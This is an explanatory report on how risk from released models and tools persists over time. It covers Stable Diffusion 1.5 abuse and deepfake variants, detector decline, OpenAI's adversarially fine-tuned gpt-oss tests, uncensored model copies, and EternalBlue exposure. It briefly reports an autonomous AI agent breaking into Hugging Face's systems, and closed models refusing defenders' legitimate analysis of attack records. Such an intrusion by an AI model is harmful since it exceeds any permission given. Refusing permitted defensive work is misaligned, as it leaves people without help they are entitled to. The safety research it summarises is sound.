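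*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Its agent, a simple learning algorithm rather than a language model, decided when to update a model that predicts flight delays. It reduced the computing time spent on updates by 88% compared with a fixed schedule, but that saved only about two seconds in total. The flight-delay model was also barely better than guessing under every update policy.

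Lenders have other costs that faster engineering wouldn't remove. Rahman and Tabassum note that when a model's scores shift sharply, risk committees and regulators may have to approve new cut-offs for granting loans. An agent also can't shorten the wait to learn which borrowers default, so the $24,000 a month that label delay adds in the example would stay the same even if retraining were free.

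## Stable Diffusion 1.5: copies that outlast withdrawal and detectors that fall behind

A hospital score or a loan model loses value when its owner stops maintaining it. In 2024, the company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, its model for generating images from written descriptions, and more than a year later a copy was still getting millions of downloads. The model has many ordinary uses in art and design, but offenders have also used it to make sexual images of children, and others have adapted models of the same family to make fake pictures of real women.

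### From release to withdrawal

The first Stable Diffusion model came out in August 2022, and version 1.5 followed later that year, with weights that anyone could download. Runway created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then dropped the request, as Hugging Face's staff explained in *Report: Legal issue(s)*.

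In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that lists billions of pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained their models on parts of it. Thiel's team at Stanford compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, so nobody on the team had to look at them. The team then used classifiers and similarity searches to find likely new cases. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A Forbes article republished by the AI Incident Database reports more than 3,000 suspected images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that over 1,000 were found, presumably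 counting only confirmed cases.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down the same month (Fortune, 2023). But removing a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel warned that the repercussions of version 1.5's training "will be with us for some time to come", and called for models built on 1.5 to be withdrawn if they lacked proper safeguards. It is uncertain how much the abuse images added to the model's abilities, since suspected ones made up only about one in two million of the dataset's images.

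Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company describing a planned withdrawal of "research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The lack of maintenance was a reason to withdraw the model, but the model still worked.

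### Copies after the takedown

In the forum thread *License Agreement Error*, a user complained that Runway's page was gone, and another user recommended a repository with the same content. Volunteers last updated that copy on 7 September 2024, so it was in place little more than a week after the takedown.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month around the start of 2025. In November 2025, the community copy's page on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads. If both figures count monthly downloads of the same copy, downloads have a half-life of roughly two and a half years. Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users, because software can download a model automatically and repeatedly. A fall in downloads also doesn't remove the model from computers that already have it.

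### Abuse images found from 2024 to 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to view child abuse material, has published counts of realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse since it began monitoring them in 2023. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for 2025, including 3,443 videos. *‘Infinite violations’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 for that year, nearly all still images. The numbers of reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the latest image count comes from bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

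| AI-made abuse material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |

The number of images fell by about a third in 2025, and the combined total rose only because of the videos. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 38% more images than in all of 2025. Press reports such as *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) put the increase at 40% because they use a slightly lower 2025 total of 4,512. Videos kept increasing during 2025. The Japan Times reported 1,286 for the first half, which leaves 2,157 for the second.

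The image totals swing so much partly because a single report can contain a large collection. Reports averaged about 36 items each in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The number of reports, which grew two and a half times in a year, may therefore be a better guide to how often people come across this material, though it can also grow because more people know where to report.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 449,298 abuse images in 2025, and about 1% of them were AI-made, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share is probably higher. Desmarais reports that analysts identify AI-made images by signs such as obvious mistakes, so they will tend to count the most realistic fakes as photographs. If 1% of the images they classified as photographs in 2025 were AI-made, the AI total would nearly double, from 4,586 to about 9,000. The IWF also can't see what people keep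 on their own devices or share through encrypted networks.

Reports from children have risen similarly. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

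None of these counts shows which model produced each image. The best evidence about version 1.5 is a case study of the child-safety group Thorn, published by the Partnership on AI (2024). It describes the model as a "uniquely high risk" and reports that, in November 2024, offender communities on the dark web still favored models based on it over any other way of producing such images. Runway had withdrawn the original less than three months earlier.

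### Deepfake variants on two hosting sites

Hawkins and colleagues looked for copies of models that someone had trained further to depict a particular real person. Using the "Celebrity" tag on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 of these variants with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

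Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face that had "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, leaving out ones that hardly anybody used. Flux is a newer family of open-weight image models, first released in August 2024. They labelled each variant by hand from its name and description. Of the Stable Diffusion variants, 7.3% depicted real people, compared with 29% of the Flux variants. About 96% of the people depicted were women, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had consented.

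For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so the study measures supply and apparent intent rather than harm. A download may lead to no images or to thousands. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people.

The study also shows that this harm depends partly on users continuing to make new variants of the released model. Each variant depicts a particular person or group, so somebody has to make a new one for each new target. On Civitai, 2,804 users had made variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. In December 2024 alone, users added almost 2,400.

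### Why the targets can't be patched

Administrators can patch a mail server, but people can't change their appearance to make a model useless, and photographs that are already public stay in circulation. Version 1.5 can do in 2026 whatever it could do in 2022, so its effectiveness hardly decays.

The harm could still shrink if viewers stopped believing what they saw. That would help against false news and some kinds of fraud, but it would do much less for the victim of a sexual fake, because an image can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is false. The IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, whose abuse ended when she was eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders still circulate free AI models based on pictures of her abuse.

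Platforms can also block known images. The IWF adds the fingerprints of realistic AI-made images to the same list it uses for photographs, so that companies can recognise copies. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. To stop it, a platform needs software that can judge pictures nobody has assessed, and such software does decay.

### Detectors tested on fakes in circulation

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested whether detectors of synthetic media work on the fakes people actually encounter. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven people labelled it as real or fake by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation,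 and they excluded items they could not classify. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, 7 to 9% differed, mostly because one of the two labellers had been unsure.

The researchers then ran nine freely available detectors, three for each medium, and compared their scores with those on the older test sets from the detectors' original publications. They also trained the detectors further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The table averages the AUROCs of the three detectors in each group.

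| Medium | Older test sets | 2024 material | 2024 material, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores for video give a fall of 41%. The video and image detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing, and the audio detectors lost nearly all of it. One image detector, DistilDIRE, scored 0.99 on a test set that included pictures from an early Stable Diffusion model, but 0.52 on the images from 2024.

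Further training recovered about four-fifths of the lost AUROC for audio, two-fifths for video and less than a fifth for images. The image detectors may have recovered so little because there were only about 1,200 pictures to train on. If so, a company with a larger collection could recover more.

The drop cannot all be attributed to decay over time, because the 2024 material differed from the older test sets in several ways at once. People had flagged it because they found it hard to judge, and it included crowded scenes, text over pictures and many languages that the developers had not planned for. A detector could have failed on such material in its first week, much as the Epic Sepsis Model failed in Michigan. The clearest sign of ageing is that two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other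 videos. Further training on the new material reduced the gap to 5%.

Openly released generators are also only one reason detectors fall behind. The videos included some from closed services such as OpenAI's Sora, and Chandra and colleagues did not separate open models from closed ones. An unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 always produces the same kind of picture, so a detector that has learned to recognise its output should keep working. Detectors fall behind because developers release new generators and users alter the old ones. Fraud detectors face a similar problem, but most of the change in generators would happen even if nobody were trying to beat the detector.

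Commercial detectors did better. The best had AUROCs of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images, but none reached 90% accuracy, the level Chandra and colleagues expect of human specialists. The audio result slightly overstates the products' performance, because the labellers had consulted commercial detectors when they could not find a recording's source.

Even the best image detector would raise mostly false alarms on a large platform if fakes were rare there. In testing, it found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, but the second figure is high partly because about 60% of the test images were fakes. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real pictures. If one picture in 1,000 on a platform is fake, then in every 10,000 pictures the detector will catch about 7 fakes and wrongly flag about 100 real pictures, so about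 14 out of 15 alarms will be false. Moderators could still use it to check pictures that someone has already reported, since fakes are more common among those.

These scores describe products from December 2024, and their makers have had two years to retrain them. More recent evidence concerns human experts. The IWF's analysts used to recognise many AI-made images by an overly polished look, but that stopped being a reliable sign during 2025, because more images were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. By March 2026, according to the IWF, its experts could often identify a fake only because they knew the child and knew that the event had never happened. Retraining can't give an automatic detector that knowledge unless somebody supplies it.

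### Hosting rules, payment companies and criminal law

Hosting sites can keep harmful variants away from casual users if they enforce their rules. Civitai says it blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images and removes another five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there meant to produce photorealistic children. Enforcement against deepfakes of adults was much weaker. Hugging Face prohibits content depicting people without their explicit consent, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants in the sample.

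The more determined users go elsewhere. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the IWF counted 202 models for making abuse images, some depicting identified victims.

Payment companies have influenced Civitai more than researchers or victims have. The site banned models of real people after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. If most of the others did not reappear in public, the ban made deepfake models considerably harder to find, though some may have moved to less visible sites. Payment processors have no such leverage over people who share models for free or sellers who accept only cryptocurrency, as at least one seller of abuse videos did.

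Britain has gone furthest in making the models themselves illegal. In March 2026 a bill to prohibit making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images was still before Parliament, and by October it was a crime to adapt or distribute models designed for that purpose. The ban probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it applies to models "designed" to produce abuse images. It does cover the specialised variants, and it gives the police a reason to act before anyone has produced a picture.

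Laws elsewhere are less complete. When the IWF reviewed them in March 2026, no US federal law explicitly prohibited such generators. Making the images was a crime there, but one district court had suggested that the Constitution might protect purely private possession of AI-made images. The European Union was still negotiating a directive, and AI-made abuse images were not illegal in every member state.

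Criminal law can reduce harm even though the copies survive, because it applies to the people who use them. It probably works best on users who are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. During South Korea's 2024 deepfake crisis, which affected more than 200 schools and universities, over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. The government then made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Anonymous offenders on the dark web are harder to deter, and the IWF's counts have kept rising, although nobody knows how high they would be without the new laws.

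### Newer generators and the harm the old one still adds

By the end of 2024, Flux was already replacing Stable Diffusion as a basis for deepfakes. In the sample from Hawkins and colleagues, deepfake variants of Flux had 722,000 downloads on Civitai after at most five months, while Stable Diffusion variants had 759,000 after as much as 26 months. The Flux variants were therefore gaining downloads about five times as fast on average. The comparison is imperfect because the sample included only variants whose names contained the base model's name, and it covered every version of Stable Diffusion.

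The rise of video supports the same conclusion. Videos made up 43% of the AI-made abuse material that the IWF assessed in 2025, but version 1.5 generates still images. Someone who uploaded an archival copy of the model, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind".

The harm that one release adds in a year is the total harm, multiplied by the share that involves the released model and by the fraction of that share that would not have happened without it. Suppose offenders make 10,000 images in the model's early period. They use the model for 80% of them, and half of those would not otherwise exist, so the release adds 4,000 images. A few years later the total is 25,000, but offenders use the old model for only 10% of them and could have made all but 4% of those with something newer. The release now adds 100 images, one-fortieth as many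 as before, even though the total has grown two and a half times.

If the real pattern is anything like this, deleting every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2026 would prevent very little abuse. Withholding it in 2022 might have prevented much more, at least until another developer released something comparable. The calculation may understate the model's lasting influence, because offenders who started with it built skills, collections and communities they could take to newer models.

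The low figure applies to one old model, not to open-weight generators as a group. The IWF reports that such models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, and that forum members warn each other against cloud services because they fear the companies could trace them. An offender who lost access to version 1.5 could easily find another open model, but one who lost access to all of them would have to risk being traced or stop.

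## gpt-oss: judging the risk of a release that cannot be undone

Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly two years after its release, when copies were already beyond its control. OpenAI tried to estimate the potential harm of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests, which they ran on the larger model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

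### Hostile versions built by the developer

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Those figures are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, producing one version for biology and one for hacking. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning experts, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, enough to retrain gpt-oss extensively but not to build a comparable model from scratch.

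OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level that OpenAI calls "High", either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices substantial help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

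Wallace and colleagues compared the hostile versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by disguising requests. They also compared the biology version with up to three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Hostile gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
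|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
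| Professional hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the hostile versions fell short of the High threshold. In biology, the hostile version generally scored slightly higher than the other open models. On most tests, at least one other open model performed about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training and web search. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

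That conclusion has better support in biology than in hacking. The biology comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the open rivals did not get the same hostile training. The hacking tests did not include open rivals, so we can't tell from them whether gpt-oss advanced what open models could do. The reassurance about hacking comes from the model's poor performance. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could break into all five simulated networks, but the hostile version of gpt-oss broke into none without hints. They estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional contest problems.

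### What a comparison made in August 2025 leaves out

The weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, but the risk they pose depends partly on the software around the model, which changes. Wallace and colleagues gave their model little more than a browser and a terminal, and they acknowledge that programs that track its progress and divide up the work could improve its results. Such programs might correct many of its failures in the hacking tests, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

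Cheaper computing would mostly let more people carry out the retraining, since the tests already assumed a rich attacker. If the cost halved every year, a project that cost $2 million in 2025 would cost $125,000 in 2029. Repeated attempts would become cheaper too. But hundreds of attempts on a live system could alert its owner, so the saving matters most for work attackers can do in private, such as searching published code for flaws.

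Newer models have the opposite effect, because an attacker who can download something better gains little from gpt-oss. A better model for hacking was available by September 2026, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight Chinese model could build complete attacks by itself.

gpt-oss may take longer to become redundant in biology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist hostile retraining over ten times as well as safeguards added later. If future developers filter thoroughly, their models could surpass gpt-oss at everything except dangerous biology, and attackers would still have a reason to use gpt-oss. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving some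 of the biology-related material, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

The comparison with o3 may also become less reassuring over time. OpenAI can strengthen o3's safeguards or switch the model off, so an attacker who could trick it into helping in 2025 might not be able to do so later. gpt-oss would then add more to what attackers can get from closed models than it did at release.

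### Marginal risk and a series of small steps

The marginal-risk method compares a new model with those attackers can already download. If one of those is equally capable, withholding the new model prevents hardly any attacks and denies it to everyone with a legitimate use. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

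The main objection is that each developer can justify its release by pointing to the previous one. Suppose developers score models on a 100-point scale of dangerous ability and agree that an open model at 60 would be unacceptable, but consider a release harmless if it scores at most 5 points above the best existing open model. If the best one scores 30, six releases in a row can pass this test and take open models to 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

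OpenAI's first question sets an absolute limit, since whether a model reaches High doesn't depend on what others have released. But such a limit stops the series of releases only if other developers observe it too. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model another would consider too dangerous, because there is no common standard. They recommend basing releases on demonstrated safety rather than precedent.

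A defender of the marginal-risk method could answer that this is an argument for common rules rather than for restraint by one company. If five competitors are about to publish equivalent models, it makes little difference whether a sixth holds back. This answer is persuasive when the other releases are certain and imminent, but weaker when a developer merely expects them, since its own release may convince the others to go ahead.

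*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead compares the total costs and benefits of open models at different levels of ability. It argues that at one level the benefits, though uncertain, exceed the costs, even with many deaths, but that at higher levels release is harmful overall. A series of small steps can't get around this comparison, but it requires estimates of total harm and total benefit, which are much harder to obtain than a difference between two test scores.

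### Altered copies on Hugging Face

People who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has altered. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports more than 6,500 in July. The July count covers three labels for models without safeguards, so comparing it with the May count doesn't show how fast the number grew.

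The alterations do make models comply with more unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of altered models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered ones with substantially more.

Fewer than one in 100 models on Hugging Face carries such a label, based on the 851,000 models there that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The counts don't show how many of the altered models are versions of gpt-oss, or how many people use them to do harm.

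In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3, to users who accepted certain conditions, and an unrestricted version of a different model. Other uploaders' models advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. The removal probably did little to hinder anyone looking for such a model.

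Removing all of them might achieve more. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that offering a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. But Hugging Face's rules make a general removal difficult. They prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily have that purpose, as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and distributing the modified models to everyone.

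### Why biological misuse may fade more slowly

Defenders can patch software but not the human body. Even a model that finds new software flaws can become less useful to attackers, because defenders can run it on their own code and fix what it finds. But a working method for producing a pathogen will probably still work in ten years. Vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders can reduce the danger, but they take years to build and need continued government funding.

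The difference in half-life could be large. In the earlier mail-server example, the effectiveness of an attack model halved every eight months, so 1/64 of it would remain after four years. If the half-life for biological misuse were ten years, 76% would remain over the same period. The ten-year figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

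Slow decay matters much more if the initial harm is large, and in biology the size of that harm is very uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks with a harmless virus, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

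Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that this result does not show AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

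Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, the first of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A risk estimate based on this trial could therefore start anywhere from a modest reduction in novices' success to well over a doubling, before accounting for how fast the harm decays.

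The trial is a rough guide to what gpt-oss could have done for novices in 2025, because participants had access to o3, and the hostile version of gpt-oss was no better than o3 on nearly all the biology tests. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. More skilled users might get more help from the same models, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. Real attackers, however, would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

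### Benefits that nobody can withdraw

Open weights also protect legitimate users from losing access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company switched the models off worldwide. Access returned less than three weeks later, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

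Hugging Face had a similar problem the next month, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its security team asked leading closed models to analyse the records of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained malicious code. The team used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Closed-model providers could avoid some of these failures by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but the defenders would still depend on the provider's permission.

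Because gpt-oss is open, a company running its own copy can also keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. In the Coinbase test, switching to a newer version of a closed model reduced the share of fraud caught by 22 percentage points.

The value of all this is hard to estimate. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, but a download can be worth a great deal or nothing. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred likely benefits from research on open-source software and open science.

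A permanent copy of gpt-oss doesn't guarantee a permanent benefit, because its user has to pay for hardware and staff, and the model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. A better open model will usually replace gpt-oss for both legitimate users and attackers, so the benefit and harm added by the 2025 release should often shrink together. Dangerous biology could be an exception. If developers filter that knowledge out of newer models, legitimate users will move on to those models while some attackers keep gpt-oss.

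## EternalBlue: how long a leaked attack tool stays useful

gpt-oss has been public for only 16 months, too short a time to show how long a released capability stays useful to attackers. EternalBlue has a record of more than nine years. It is an *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into a computer, and it works on Windows machines that lack a fix from 2017. EternalBlue contains no AI, but as with downloaded model weights, anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it.

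### Two outbreaks after the fix

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had EternalBlue for about five years before it leaked, according to ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*. In mid-2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had stolen attack tools from hackers linked to the NSA. The group tried to auction them, then published EternalBlue in April 2017, according to Security Magazine. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, on 14 March.

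In May came the outbreak of WannaCry, a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It encrypted people's files and demanded about $300 to restore them, according to Security Affairs' *WannaCry, the ransomware attack that changed the history of cybersecurity*. Verdict reports that it hit over 200,000 computers. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, struck in late June, mainly in Ukraine and Russia. It looked like ransomware too, but *Scanner Shows EternalBlue Vulnerability Unpatched on Thousands of Machines* reports that the attackers never intended to restore anything and that the infected machines became useless.

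Criminals used EternalBlue more after these outbreaks. The security company Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that attackers had used it against more than 2 million users in the year to May 2018, and that the number of users targeted had risen tenfold by April 2018. SC Magazine's *Attempted cyberattacks using EternalBlue exploit soar in recent months* reports that ESET, another security company, recorded its highest number of detections in February and March 2019. These figures include failed attempts, so successful attacks may have peaked earlier. Still, attempts kept rising for nearly two years after the leak, which a decay curve that peaks on release day would miss.

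### How many machines stayed exposed

Published counts of exposed machines differ greatly. Rapid7 (2019), a security company that scans the internet, explains that the count depends on how researchers scan, where they scan from, and what they are trying to count. The main figures, shown in the table, come from Rapid7 (2017), Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*, SecurityWeek, Information Security Buzz, Dissent's *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (2019), and Kopriva's *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (2022).

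| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | over 800,000 | Windows machines with file sharing open to the internet, with or without the fix |
| June 2017 | 91,081 | Internet-facing machines that Shodan identified as vulnerable |
| July 2017 | over 50,000 | Vulnerable machines in networks that people tested with a free tool |
| 2018 | 29% of Windows PCs | One security company's estimate, including PCs not open to the internet |
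| May 2019 | 1 to 1.7 million | Internet-facing machines, on a looser definition of "vulnerable" |
| July 2022 | 5,565 | Internet-facing machines that Shodan identified as vulnerable |

About 2.2 million machines supported an obsolete version of Windows file sharing in June 2017, and almost a million were still using it in 2019, according to Verdict. Exposure therefore also fell by more than half on this measure. The 2019 figure includes some machines that had the fix, so it does not show that exposure rose tenfold from 2017.

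The best comparison is between the two counts of vulnerable machines from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. These counts imply a decay rate of about 0.55 per year, or a half-life of 15 months. Some of the machines in the 2022 count were decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. If as many as half were decoys, which Kopriva thinks unlikely, the half-life would be 12 months.

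Some machines were left open to this famous flaw for five years, probably because nobody was managing them. Rapid7 (2020) noticed that most exposed Windows machines still had the default network name from an automatic installation. Their owners had probably never meant to put them on the internet and may not have known they were there, in which case even a well-publicised warning would not have prompted them to fix the flaw.

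Internet-wide scans also miss machines inside company networks, where a single unpatched computer can be enough to let an attack spread. SecurityWeek describes a network of about 10,000 machines in which administrators found just two still vulnerable. If a company has 1,000 machines and each has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, at least one almost certainly is. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the probability that at least one is vulnerable is still 63%. Across many such companies, a 99% fall in the number of vulnerable machines would therefore reduce the number of companies with a weak point by only about a third. The real decline would be steeper, since an administrator who updates one machine usually updates the others. Even so, an attack tool's effectiveness can decay more slowly than the number of machines it works on.

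More recent antivirus data show that WannaCry was still the most common ransomware family that Kaspersky identified by name in the second quarter of 2026. It accounted for 7.14% of the 71,860 users whom ransomware attacked, or about 5,100 people, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. The figures in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* work out at about 4,500, and those in its *IT threat evolution in Q3 2023. Non-mobile statistics* at about 6,800. At that rate, the number of users attacked halves every four to seven years, depending on which quarter of 2026 is used. The estimate is rough, because these are attacks that Kaspersky's software blocked and its number of customers may have changed. But it suggests that the last infected machines disappear much more slowly than the first ones did. WannaCry also needs no upkeep,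 because old infections keep trying to spread even if its makers have lost interest.

EternalBlue no longer appears among the main routes into company networks that ESET lists for the first half of 2026, but other old flaws do. One from 2015 and one from 2017 together accounted for 12% of the intrusion attempts in that list, and two more from 2017 accounted for 7% of all the malware ESET detected. EternalBlue may have faded faster than these flaws partly because it was so notorious.

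### How long secret flaws last

Before the leak and the fix, only a few people knew of the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. A flaw with no public fix is called a *zero-day*, because the software's maker has had zero days to repair it. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how long zero-days stay secret. They obtained data on 207 exploits from a private research group they call BUSBY. The group had found most of the flaws itself between 2002 and 2016.

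Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once somebody else had made its flaw public. Many were still alive when the data ended in March 2016, so nobody knew their full lifetimes. Leaving those out would make lifetimes look too short, since the longest-lived exploits are the likeliest to be still alive. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, and the usual way to handle them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

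$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here S(t) is the probability of surviving to age t, dᵢ is the number of exploits that die at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still alive and under observation just before tᵢ. Suppose two of ten exploits die in their first year, and three of the remaining eight are so new that the study ends before they get any older. If one of the other five dies in its second year, the estimated chance of surviving two years is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. The three new exploits count towards the first year but not the second, because researchers could observe them only in the first.

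Ablon and Bogart applied this method to the 127 exploits with suitable records. Half survived for at least 5.07 years. A quarter died within 1.51 years, and a quarter lived longer than 9.53 years. The survival curve never reached zero, so they had to assume a constant death rate to calculate the average life, which came to 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

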